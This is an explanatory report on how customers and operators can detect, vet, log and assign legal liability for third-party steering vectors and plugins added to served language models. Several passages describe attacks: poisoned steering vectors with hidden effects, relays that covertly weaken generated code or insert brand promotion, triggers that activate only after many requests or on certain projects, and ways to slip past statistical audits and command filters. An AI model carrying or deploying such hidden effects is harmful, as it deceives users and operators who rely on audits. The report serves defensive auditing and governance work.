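A test at the usual 5% threshold flags about 5% of unchanged services by design, so a power of 0.05 means it flags altered services no more often than unchanged ones. The test had that power for two of the three models compressed to 8 bits. It was much better at detecting harmful fine-tuning, and could do so within the first pass through only 500 training examples.

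Detection is harder when a third party alters only some responses. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, showed that a service can evade detection by sending randomly chosen requests to another model. Wu and colleagues mixed answers from GPT-6 Astra with answers from the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. Their method flagged only 4% of the mixtures when Luna supplied a quarter of the answers, and 78% when it supplied half.

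A customer without a trusted copy of the model can compare a service's current answers with its past ones. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) does this by measuring linguistic and psychological features of the text and testing whether their distribution has shifted. The method can reveal that a vendor has replaced a steering vector since the last check, but not a hidden effect that was there from the start.

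### What a flag means

A test often flags a service for a harmless reason. Zhu and colleagues found that one older test flagged a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face every time. The service was leaving out a space at the start of each answer. When they put the space back, the test flagged the service 21% of the time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin found that some services were further from the published model than a completely different model would have been.

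Changes to instructions can also trigger a flag. Miao and colleagues tested services that ran the right model with altered settings or an added system prompt. When they told DeepSeek Flash to answer in lowercase, the test flagged it in at least 99% of audits. But for both DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, some changes they classed as large never triggered a flag. A customer therefore has reason to investigate a flag, but can't take a pass as proof that nobody has changed anything.

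None of these studies tested a steered model, and apparently no other published comparison test has either. In principle, the tests should detect any steering that noticeably changes most answers, because they compare outputs regardless of what caused the difference. The closest evidence is the high power that Zhu and colleagues found against hidden jailbreak prompts, but that result may not apply to steering. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues for evaluating tampering with a model's internals separately from tampering through its inputs. *Steering Awareness* (2025) examines whether a model can detect that it is being steered, which is a different problem from whether a customer can detect steering in the text.

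A customer who has knowingly bought a steered service cannot detect a hidden effect just by checking whether its answers differ from the original model's, because the advertised steering, such as answering in lowercase, also changes them. The customer would need to compare the service with a model that has only the advertised steering. For the poisoned style vectors that Aidakhmetov and colleagues built, creating that model would require the original texts, which the customer never sees.

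The customer can avoid this problem by testing specific behaviours instead of the whole output distribution. For example, a steering vector that makes the model write in lowercase should not change how often it refuses requests.

### Rare topics need their own prompts

A layer that acts only on certain topics can pass all the tests above. For example, if a plugin promotes Coca-Cola only when users ask about drinks, the five questions about letters, numbers and colours will not expose it, however many times the customer asks them.

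Ordinary prompts are only slightly better. If one in every thousand asks about soft drinks, a test with 100 randomly chosen prompts has a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of including no such question. The customer would need about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one, and a single answer would prove very little.

Yan and colleagues' plugin raised mentions of Coca-Cola from about 27% to 98% of answers to relevant questions. Suppose a customer already suspects that a service is promoting Coca-Cola and counts its mentions in answers to ordinary prompts. If about one prompt in 1,000 is about soft drinks and the brand comes up only in those answers, the overall rate rises from about 0.03% to 0.10%. To detect this with 80% power, the customer would have to send roughly 20,000 prompts to the service and as many to a trusted copy of the model. If the customer asked only about soft drinks,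 ten questions to each would be enough.

The customer therefore has to guess which topics to test, and testing many produces false alarms. With 100 topics and the usual 5% threshold, about five would be flagged by chance, so the customer needs a stricter threshold and more questions per topic. An effect as large as the Coca-Cola one would still take only about 20 questions per topic, or 2,000 to the service and the same 2,000 to the trusted copy. A subtler effect, or one limited to a single product in a single country, would take many more.

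Tampering can depend on conditions other than topic. The relay that activated only after 50 requests would have passed a test of 40 prompts, however well chosen, and the one that targeted Rust and Go projects would have passed any test with a Python project. A customer gets better coverage by testing with the same account, tools and session lengths as in normal use.

### Signed answers

Statistical tests also do little to detect a relay that makes one small, careful edit. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a relay that changes a single command or piece of code, then sends the altered draft back to the same model to rewrite the surrounding explanation. Because the right model wrote the explanation, a comparison of writing style finds nothing wrong. When the researchers used this attack on programming problems from the APPS test set, 99.7% of the solutions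 that passed the public tests contained the weakened code.

One proposal is for the provider to sign the parts of an answer that make an agent act. The provider puts each tool call into a standard form, so that harmless reformatting by a relay doesn't invalidate the signature, and then signs it with a private key. The relay can still read the information it needs to forward the answer. A small program on the customer's computer checks the signature before the agent acts. The program has a record of which routes should carry signatures, so a relay can't avoid the check by removing one.

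The researchers installed the system, called sign-c, on a widely used open-source relay. It rejected every altered response and no genuine ones. It added 0.0167% to the response time, or less than two milliseconds for a ten-second answer.

Overhead is therefore no reason to avoid signatures, but customers cannot add them without the provider's help. Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls. Meanwhile, customers can block commands that download from unapproved sites or install unapproved packages. In the researchers' simulations, such a filter stopped every ordinary attack and blocked 1% of harmless commands. An attacker who knew about the filter could get past it every time, for example by hosting the malicious file on an approved site.

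Signing only tool calls doesn't protect the ordinary text of an answer, so a relay could still insert a brand recommendation there. The sign-c system can optionally encrypt the message body, which should make that harder. Signing the full message would also expose such an edit, but Luo and colleagues found that doing so led to false rejections when honest relays reformatted the message.

Neither choice helps with steering in the provider's own engine. Suppose a vendor's plugin makes the model recommend a particular software package. The model writes the tool call, the provider signs it, and the customer's program correctly accepts the signature. The signature proves only who sent the tool call and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. The plugin acted before the signing, and the provider may not know about its hidden effect either. Luo and colleagues studied only tampering along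 the route and excluded providers that interfere with the model.

### Attested relays

A customer can also use a relay that is technically unable to tamper with messages. Xie, Wu and colleagues built one, called AEGIS, and describe it in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026). It handles messages inside an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or change. The hardware computes a measurement, which is a hash of the program loaded into the enclave, and signs it to produce an attestation. The customer's software sends the message only if the measurement matches the one it expects.

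AEGIS runs only the code that carries messages, 851 lines in all, inside the enclave and keeps accounts and billing outside. It blocked all four types of relay attack that Liu and colleagues had described, including secretly copying passwords, which signatures can't prevent. It added about six milliseconds per request and required no changes by the model provider.

Xie and colleagues write that attestation "proves code identity, not benignity". A malicious program also has a valid measurement, so someone has to read the code and confirm that the measurement belongs to it. This is realistic for the relay, which has 851 lines of code. The researchers planted ten violations of the relay's security rules in the code and asked two coding agents to find them. One found eight and the other found all ten. A serving engine with its plugins and libraries is far larger, so a review would be much more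 likely to miss something.

AEGIS also assumes that the provider and its model are honest. It delivers a steered answer just as faithfully as an unsteered one. To learn anything about steering, the customer would need an attestation from the machine that runs the model.

### A vector loaded after the measurement

Operators can also run a serving engine in protected hardware, which must then measure the weights as well as the software. Measuring both is still not enough to detect steering. Suppose the hardware measures the engine and the weights at nine o'clock, and the customer confirms that both are correct. At five past nine, the engine reads a steering vector from a file and begins adding it to the activations. The measurement still matches because the program and the weights have not changed. Hashes of the weight files miss steering for the same reason.

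The operator could close this gap by including the vector in the original measurement. Any change to the vector would then change the measurement, and customers could refuse to send messages until they had approved the new one. This suits a service with one fixed vector but would be impractical for a system like vLLM-Lens, which can accept a different vector with every request.

For those systems, the engine would have to measure each vector when it loads it. It could compute

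s = H(vector, layers, strength, rules for when to apply it)

where H is a hash function, and include s in the signed evidence. AEGIS already uses a hardware feature that lets a program add its own data to an attestation, so the basic mechanism exists. The strength and layers have to be part of the hash because the same vector can be harmless at one strength and dangerous at another.

An attestation made at 9:00 does not cover a vector loaded at 9:05, so an operator could load the approved vector for the check and a different one for the answer. To prevent this, the engine would need to attach s to each answer and sign the two together. The operator's internal logs could also record s for later investigations.

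All of this depends on the measured engine recording every edit. If the engine can load new Python code after the measurement, a plugin could change the activations without reporting it. An intruder who entered the protected area, as one did at NEAR AI, could do the same. The engine would therefore have to reject any code or vector it had not measured first.

Even a complete record would identify the vector without showing what it does. If the customer had approved a poisoned Spanish vector, the engine would still report the expected hash with every harmful answer.

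## How can an operator vet, limit and record a vendor's layer?

An operator can keep a vendor's code off the server, load only the exact vector it has tested, and record enough about each answer to investigate it later. These measures would stop most attacks that arrive through software packages. They protect less well against a vector with a hidden effect, because only testing can reveal the effect and nobody can test everything.

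Suppose a company runs Llama-3.1-8B as a customer help service and wants answers in bullet points. A vendor offers a steering vector and recommends adding it at layer 14 with a strength of 4. The company should first try the options that need no vendor. It can ask for bullet points in the system prompt, or compute its own vector, which takes only a few dozen prompts. It might still buy the vendor's vector if the model often fails to follow the system prompt, or if that vector keeps answers in bullet points more reliably in long conversations.

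### Ask for data instead of code

The operator should ask for the vector as a plain data file and write its own steering code, since adding a fixed vector at one layer takes only a few lines. The vendor's code then never runs on the server, so an attacker who takes over the vendor's publishing account, as happened to LiteLLM, can't use that account to run malware there. The vendor can often supply conditional steering as data too, such as a direction, a threshold and a vector.

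The usual data-only format is safetensors. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes it as a short JSON header followed by raw numbers, designed so that a file cannot run code when loaded. Older formats are still a risk. In July 2026, Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) disclosed a flaw in a library of vision models that let a malicious model file run an attacker's program when a user opened it.

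Outside experts have reviewed safetensors. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, found no high-severity flaws, but three of their smaller findings matter here:

- In the version they reviewed, anyone could append extra data to a valid file, and so build one that two programs would read as two different models. The operator can check the size. A vector of 4,096 numbers at four bytes each takes 16,384 bytes plus a short header, so a file of several megabytes needs an explanation.
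- The library accepted infinite values and "not a number". A single one in the vector would spread through the later layers and ruin every answer, so the operator's code should reject them.
- The tool for converting PyTorch files to safetensors could run code hidden in the original. If the vendor supplies only a pickle file, the operator should convert it on an isolated machine.

A safe format does nothing about what the numbers do to the model.

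### Signatures and fixed hashes

A signature shows that the file came from the vendor and that nobody has changed it since. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains the Open Source Security Foundation's standard for signing models. The publisher lists every file in a bundle with its hash and signs the list. The bundle can include weights, settings, tokenizers and datasets, so a vendor could sign a vector, its settings and its example texts together. The vendor would need to put the layer and strength in a settings file, because in June 2025 the standard did not yet support custom fields in the list.

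Signing the bundle as a whole protects the combination of vector and settings. If the vendor signed each file separately, an attacker could pair the genuine bullet-point vector with genuine settings from another product. Both signatures would be valid even if those settings made the strength ten times too high.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition for AI security, advises checking a file's signature after downloading it and again just before loading it. The second check detects whether someone has replaced the file on the operator's own disk. The coalition acknowledges that a signature does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A vendor can also sign claims about test results, for instance that the vector raised the attack success rate by less than one percentage point on a named model at strength 4. The vendor can't later deny making a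 signed claim, even if the claim is false.

A signature check accepts any version the vendor signs, including later ones the operator hasn't tested. The operator should therefore record the hash of the version it tested and refuse to load any other. In October 2026, in the second of that year's two attacks on LiteLLM, the project's release pipeline signed the malicious version 1.107.0. That version had a new hash, so a server that accepted only an earlier hash would have rejected it. However, the operator doesn't get security fixes until it approves them. This delay matters for plugin code but hardly at all for a vector, which has no security holes to fix.

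According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Signing is far less common for steering files. Yan and colleagues found no signatures in any of the eight libraries and formats they audited.

### An inventory with room for the vector

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. It doesn't detect problems by itself, but if someone finds a poisoned vector and publishes its hash, an operator with a good inventory can find every server that uses that vector within minutes.

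In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of minimum elements for AI systems. CycloneDX, a widely used inventory format, also covers AI models. CycloneDX's *cdx:ai-ml Namespace Taxonomy* defines its special fields, and OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* explains how to use the format. Neither scheme mentions steering, but both have room for parts of it:

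| What to list | Entry for the bullet-point vector | G7 elements | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | Llama-3.1-8B and the hash of its weights | Model identifier and hash | Model component |
| Example texts | Source and hash | Dataset provenance and hash | Data component |
| Vector | File name and hash | No element of its own | No type of its own, but a single file can be a component |
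| Layer and strength | 14 and 4 | None | A free placeholder |

The G7's hash element covers the model file "or other model related artifacts", which could include a steering vector. CycloneDX lists ways of tuning a model, including LoRA adapters and trained prompts, but not steering. An operator can make up a field such as `steering_strength`, but another company's software won't be able to interpret it. Agreeing on standard field names would be an easy improvement.

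An operator that installs a plugin also needs an ordinary software inventory of the code and its dependencies. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) sets out the general rules. Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC (2026), says that these rules apply to all software but that AI systems may need additional elements.

Some people who share vectors already supply much of the information. The colored-dye page for *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* lists three target models, the layer for each, and the dataset. Hanish's *Sparse & one-bit sentiment steering vectors for GPT-1* recommends a layer and a strength and uses the safetensors format.

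An inventory of vectors is reliable only if the server rejects any vector that is not on it. This check matters because Ko and colleagues let a request override the configured vector, and vLLM-Lens takes vectors from requests by design.

### When the vendor wants to keep secrets

Vendors have understandable reasons for secrecy. The bullet-point vector fits in 16 kilobytes, and a customer who copies the file has copied the product. The example texts may come from another customer's documents, and a vendor may also fear that competitors will learn its method from them.

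Keeping the vector itself secret is nearly hopeless once it runs on the operator's machine. The operator can record an activation just before and just after the edit and subtract:

h′ − h = αv

An operator can recover a fixed steering vector, which is the vendor's whole product, by subtracting the activations that enter the vendor's layer from those that leave it. A vendor therefore gains little by hiding the vector in closed code, and would do better to supply it as data under a contract that forbids copying. A vendor that hosts the model can keep the vector secret, but its customers can then test only the model's answers.

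The texts are easier to protect. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends binding an inventory to a dataset without exposing the data. The vendor lists the dataset's hash in the inventory and keeps the texts private. In a dispute, the vendor must produce texts that match the hash, so it can't substitute a cleaned-up set.

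The two sides can also appoint an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement, reads the texts at the vendor's office, recomputes the vector and tests it. CoSAI's scheme lets someone other than the producer add signed claims, so the auditor could publish the results next to the vector's hash without revealing the texts. The auditor should spend most of the audit testing how the model behaves with the vector, because poisoned texts can look harmless.

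The operator should keep at least some of its test prompts private, because a vendor that knows them can adjust the vector until it passes. Acceptance tests don't require the vendor's texts or source code, so the operator can accept the vendor keeping those secret. If a vendor forbids testing, the operator should buy elsewhere.

### What to test before accepting the vector

Some vectors don't work. *Same recipe, different curves*, a personal blog post by bamdad, describes a formality vector that had no effect on Mistral-7B. A stability check showed that the vector was noise, though the model had seemed to resist steering.

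To interpret the results, the operator should run the same prompts through four versions of the service:

1. The model without steering.
2. The model with a system prompt that asks for bullet points.
3. The model with the vendor's vector at layer 14 and strength 4.
4. The model with a random vector of the same length at the same layer and strength.

The second version shows whether writing in bullet points affects refusals by itself. The fourth shows how much damage comes from pushing the activations that hard in any direction, since Korznikov and colleagues found that random vectors can weaken refusals too. If the vendor's vector does much more harm than either, its direction is probably the cause. The operator can't tell from this test whether the vendor did it on purpose, but has reason to reject the vector either way.

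The prompts should include plain harmful requests, the same requests with several jailbreaks, and harmless requests that sound alarming. They should also cover behaviour the vendor never advertised. For a customer help service, that includes recommending products, comparing competitors, quoting prices from a supplied document and calling tools. Varying the date and the formatting may expose a simple trigger. In each case, the bullet-point vector should change only the layout.

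The test has to use the production settings, since the system prompt alone can greatly change the effect of an edit. The chat template, adapters, grammar constraints and other steering vectors can also change it. Five optional components, each on or off, give 32 combinations, so the operator should approve a few combinations by name and configure the server to reject the rest.

An operator should test the steering strength separately. In *LSMAS (LLM Security Modeling via Activation Steering)*, Kuang, Ismail and colleagues vary the strength in small steps and report tipping points, where a small change has a large effect on the model's behaviour. An operator that plans to use a strength of 4 should therefore also try 3, 5 and 6. If refusals drop sharply at 5, then 4 is too close to the tipping point.

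If the operator removes the vector's refusal component as a precaution, it should do so before these tests, so that the tests cover the version it will serve.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose the steered model refuses all 100 harmful requests in the test. The true failure rate could still be about 3%. If each request independently has a probability p of getting a harmful answer, the chance of seeing none in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that 95% confidence leaves open is the one that makes this chance 5%:

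p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For a service that receives 1,000 harmful requests a day, 3% means 30 harmful answers daily from a model with a perfect test score.

The real uncertainty is larger than this calculation shows. The operator learns much less from a hundred rewordings of one request than from a hundred different requests, because the model tends to respond to rewordings in the same way. The automatic judge also makes mistakes. If it recognises only 80% of harmful answers, the limit for 100 clean tests rises from 3.0% to 3.7%. The calculation also applies only to requests like those in the test, and an attacker will look for other kinds.

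Most models fail some requests even without steering, so an operator should test whether the vector makes them fail more often. Smaller changes take more tests to detect. On Llama-3.1-8B, Goyal and Daumé found that steering cut safe responses from 55% to 27% under jailbreaks, but only from 97% to 93% for plain requests. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, an operator would need about 50 prompts with the vector and 50 without under jailbreaks, and about 465 of each for plain requests. An operator that can run only a few tests should therefore use many of them on jailbreaks.

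Testing the model with and without the vector on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that among 500 prompts, 20 get a harmful answer only with the vector and 5 only without it. If the vector had no effect on safety, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time.

No realistic number of tests can rule out a trigger that only the vendor knows. Such a trigger is easier to hide in a plugin than in a fixed vector, because a plugin's code can check each prompt and act only on some of them. This is another reason to prefer a layer supplied as data over one supplied as code.

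### Limits on the running service

The operator's steering code should accept only approved hashes, layers and strengths. A cap on α alone is not enough, because a vendor can double the length of the vector and halve α without changing the effect. A better measure is the size of the push relative to a typical activation:

dose = |α|‖v‖ / typical ‖h‖

If v has a length of 0.5, α is 4 and a typical activation at that layer has a length of 10, the dose is 0.2. Both bamdad and Hanish scale strength this way. Korznikov and colleagues' random vectors had doses of about 0.5 to 0.75, so a cap of 0.25 would have excluded them. However, no study has established a safe dose, and two of the poisoned vectors that Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested still worked at reduced strength. The cap is most useful against accidents, such as an engineer typing 40 instead of 4.

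If the product comes only as a plugin, the operator should name it in `VLLM_PLUGINS`, because vLLM otherwise loads every general plugin it finds. vLLM's security guide warns against copying this list from one deployment to another without reviewing what each plugin does. The operator should also leave every unnecessary package off the server, because the list contains only names and an installed package can run code before vLLM reads the list.

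The operator should next put a reverse proxy, a server that filters incoming traffic, in front of the engine. The help service needs only the chat route. vLLM has other routes that work without the API key, including `/update_weights`, which can change the model, and `/pause`, which stops it from answering. The proxy should block all of these. It should also delete any steering settings from customers' requests, because a customer could otherwise replace the approved vector.

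The engine should also have no access to the internet and hold only the passwords and cloud keys it needs. In the first LiteLLM attack, in March 2026, the malware had to send stolen keys to an outside domain, and blocking outgoing traffic would have prevented this. At NEAR AI, an intruder took over one server and then reached other systems. Tighter separation between systems might have contained that breach.

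Isolation does not protect the model's answers, because a steering plugin has to run inside the engine. The plugin could hide stolen information in the service's responses to an accomplice posing as a customer.

### A log entry that explains an answer

Suppose a customer complains that the help service gave dangerous advice three weeks ago. To find out whether the vector contributed, an investigator needs to know exactly what was running when the model wrote that answer. The configuration file may be no help, because someone may have changed it since or a request may have overridden it. The operator should therefore log the settings that the engine actually used for each request:

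| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Request | Identifier, time and server |
| Model | Hashes of the weights, tokenizer and chat template, and any adapters |
| Software | Hash of the server image, which fixes the versions of the engine and plugins |
| Steering | Vector hash, layers, strength, any rescaling, and the tokens it applied to |
| Conditions | Whether each conditional edit fired, and the score that triggered it |
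| Other edits | Other vectors and logit processors, with their settings and order |
| Sampling | Temperature, random seed and other settings |
| Cache | Whether the engine reused stored results, and under which steering settings it had computed them |
| Text | The full input and output as tokens, including the system prompt |
| Approval | A link to the test report for this combination |

The steering fields in a log entry are based on the settings that existing tools let users change. For example, according to PyPI, a steering request in vLLM-Lens can specify layers, a scale, token positions and whether to match the vector's size to the activation's. If the entry omitted whether the sizes were matched, an investigator could not tell from it how strongly the vector changed the activation.

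With this record, the investigator can run the same tokens through the model with and without the vector and compare the probability of each token in the answer. If "Sure" had a 60% chance of opening the answer with the vector and 5% without it, steering made that opening twelve times as likely. This works better than trying to regenerate the identical answer, because small differences in GPU arithmetic can change the text.

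The operator's own code should write the log and send it to a machine where the engine can add entries but not change them. A malicious plugin that wrote its own log could leave out some of its changes. Even the operator's log is limited to the information available to the operator's code. If a plugin is declared to edit layer 14 but secretly edits layer 20, the entry will still list layer 14.

### Should the operator log activations too?

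Logging activations could catch that plugin, but it takes a lot of storage. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B produces 4,096 numbers per token, or about 8 kilobytes at two bytes each. For a million requests a day of 1,000 tokens each, logging that layer would take about 8 terabytes a day. The log entries above would take less than 10 gigabytes a day if each is under 10 kilobytes.

When an operator records activations, speed is a smaller problem than storage. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes DMI-Lib, a tool that copies activations out of the GPU while the model runs. The tool slowed batch processing by 0.4% to 6.8% and online serving by about 6% on average. When activations arrive faster than the system can export them, the operator must either delay the model or skip some requests. Recording can also alter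 the answers slightly. The model's output stayed identical to the last bit at most of the points Yu and colleagues tested, but it changed at some because the compiler could no longer combine certain steps.

Most of this data would be redundant, because an investigator can recompute the activations from the logged tokens and settings. Live recording adds information only when the plugin may be doing something other than what was logged. To check for this, the operator can measure h′ − h at every layer on a small random sample of answers and confirm that it equals αv at layer 14 and zero elsewhere. A small sample is enough for this check, though it could miss a plugin that deviates in one answer in a thousand. For routine monitoring, the operator can save one number per token, such as the activation's component along the refusal direction, which takes about 2 kilobytes for 1,000 tokens.

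IBM's plugin can save activations as safetensors or in PyTorch's own format. Safetensors is the better choice for evidence that other people will have to open.

Privacy is the stronger objection to both kinds of log. The tokens contain the customer's conversation, and the activations carry much of the same content in a form that ordinary privacy filters can't search for names and addresses. But keeping less data makes investigations harder, as Anthropic found in 2025.

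A reasonable compromise is to keep the settings for years and the text, encrypted and open only to named investigators, for about a month, unless the law requires a different period. Once the text is deleted, investigators can no longer use the log to explain an answer, but they can still see which requests the vector affected. A customer who complains later can supply the conversation.

### Release, rollback and withdrawal

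The operator should first turn on the vendor's layer for about 1% of customers and expand in stages, while keeping a randomly chosen group on the unsteered model. It can then compare refusals, complaints and brand mentions in the two groups on real questions. Outside customers often can't do this because they have no trusted copy of the model to compare with.

Releasing a steering vector to 1% of traffic first limits the damage from a fault but doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice it. If the service gives 100,000 answers a day, this stage covers 1,000 of them. A fault in one answer in 10,000 would appear about once every ten days, and someone would still have to recognise it. There appear to be no published accounts of a staged release of a steering vector, so the case for staging rests on experience with other software.

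The off switch should set the steering strength to zero on every server without the vendor's help, and the operator should practise using it. Without the vector, the help service would go back to writing paragraphs, which is harmless. Switching off a vector that strengthens refusals may make the model less safe, so an operator that uses one should keep the previous approved version ready to load.

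Even after the steering strength is set to zero, the engine may still hold results it computed while steering was on. vLLM has a route for clearing them, but only in a development mode that, according to its guide, should never be used in production. Restarting the engine is the safer way to clear its memory. Open conversations also contain steered answers, which the model processes again with each new message. If the vector was dangerous, the operator should close those conversations.

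If a vector is in a data-only format, the operator can delete the file from the servers, keep one copy as evidence, and search the log for the file's hash to find the customers who received steered answers. Removing a plugin takes more work because it may have left files in the cache directories or copied passwords. The operator should rebuild the server from a clean image, discard the caches and replace every credential the engine could reach.

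## Who is responsible when a vendor's layer causes harm?

As of early December 2026, no law in the EU or the United States appears to mention steering layers. Who pays when a layer causes harm therefore depends on general rules on AI, software security, defective products and contracts. Under those rules, the company that offers a chatbot to the public is usually responsible to its customers first. It can try to recover the cost from the vendor, which is much easier with a good contract and a record of what the vendor's layer did.

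The EU's AI Act distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. A company that builds a chatbot on an open model and offers it under its own brand is usually both provider and deployer of the system, while the model's developer remains the provider of the model. The Act also covers providers outside the EU. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, shows that this rule remains after this summer's changes.

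### Does steering make someone the provider of a new model?

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model, a category that includes nearly every chat model, has to document the model, give information about it to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Someone who modifies the model can become the provider of the modified version. The Act does not specify when this happens, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, do.

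In section 3.2 of its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) treats those who modify a model as providers only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risk that comes with the most capable models). Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

Steering uses far less compute than this threshold. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold of one third is 2.4 × 10²³. To compute a difference-in-means vector from 40 texts of 100 tokens each, a vendor runs 4,000 tokens through the model once. At about two operations per parameter per token, this takes 6.4 × 10¹³ operations, and the threshold is nearly four billion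 times higher.

Even those operations may not count, because making a steering vector updates no parameters, and for models without systemic risk the guidelines define training compute as compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, a fixed threshold applies instead. It is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other, and steering takes far less compute than either.

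Whether it escapes the rule altogether is less certain. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is firmer than the guidelines, since it says modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed one third. But it also says that the guidelines are not binding, that each case must be assessed individually, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A court that looked at effects rather than compute could reach a different result. Removing a single direction can suppress most of a model's refusals, and the same kind of edit to a model with systemic risk might well change that risk significantly. The Commission also justifies its threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee the new risks from a large modification. That reasoning applies to steering vectors too, since a developer can't foresee what a third party's vector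 will do.

The vendor would reply that it has not modified the model, because the weights are unchanged. The guidelines give this view some support, since they suggest that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made a modification. But they also describe fine-tuning as only one way to modify a model, so other methods could count too.

In practice, steering almost certainly falls outside the rule for now, because the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. Someone who publishes a model with the refusal direction permanently removed from its weights also stays under the threshold, because the removal takes only a little matrix arithmetic and no training. The criterion measures how much work a modification took, which is a poor guide to its effect when so little work can remove a model's refusals.

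A vendor that became a provider would have to document only its modification, for example the vector and the texts used to derive it. If the model carried systemic risk, the vendor would also have to notify the Commission and assess those risks.

A company can become the provider of a model without modifying it. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU market, the Commission regards whoever builds the model into a system and offers that system in the EU as the model's provider. It therefore makes sense for an operator to check the licence for such an exclusion before considering whether steering makes it a provider.

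The licence also affects whether the developer must provide documentation under the AI Act. Free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from this duty, but the Commission does not accept a licence as open-source if it requires separate permission above a certain number of users. Llama 3.1's licence requires this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Even developers who are not exempt have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before 2 August 2025, so an operator that steers an older open model may get no AI Act documentation for it until then.

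### Article 25 and the supply chain

The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those that assess a person's creditworthiness. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page divides responsibility along the supply chain. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk.

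None of these tests involves compute. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. High-risk systems must be accurate and robust, so adding a vector that makes a system much easier to manipulate could qualify. The vendor only supplies the vector, so the company that installs it is the one modifying the system and takes on the provider's duties. The company can reduce this risk by listing in the original assessment the vectors and strengths it expects to use.

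The previous provider then has to cooperate with the new one. Since this summer's amendments, this explicitly includes disclosing known limitations and failure modes and giving targeted access for testing. A provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies it with a model, tool, service or component to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. A vendor's vector, plugin or hosted steering service would fit this description. The rule exempts tools and components released under a free and open-source licence, so the provider of a credit-scoring system could use an open-source steering plugin and have no right to a written agreement with its developers. The exemption does not cover general-purpose AI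 models.

A service is not exempt just because it is free, a point Schnurr (2026) makes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* about web services that AI agents call. Schnurr, whose paper had support from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, also warns that vague duties could make suppliers refuse to serve high-risk customers. Schnurr adds that a company may have a contract with its cloud host but none with the suppliers behind the host. If the host chose the steering vector, its customer may not know the vendor's name.

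Trade secrets are also likely to cause disputes. Article 25(5) protects them in connection with paragraphs 2 and 3 but does not mention paragraph 4, which covers suppliers. Under a recital, suppliers' trade secrets should be protected too, but recitals are part of the Act's non-binding introduction. A vendor that wants to keep its example texts confidential should put that in the agreement.

Article 25 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard on quality management was ready, according to European Parliament Research's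 *AI Act*.

A system already on the market when the rules take effect is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. A lender that launched a credit-scoring system in 2026 and added a steering layer in 2028 could therefore lose the exemption and have to bring the whole system into compliance.

### Logs, incidents and duties already in force

Once the high-risk rules apply, a system must record events automatically, and both provider and deployer must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The logs must help identify substantial modifications, so they should include changes of steering vector, although the Act does not list these. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider. The provider normally has up to 15 days to report it to the authorities, ten if someone has died, and two for the most serious disruptions.

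An ordinary customer-service chatbot is not high-risk, so these duties would not cover it, but users must still be told that it is an AI system. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks would have to disclose their chatbots from August 2026, despite the delay for high-risk systems. The article describes this as a duty of deployers, whereas the Act places it on providers. A bank with its own branded chatbot is usually both.

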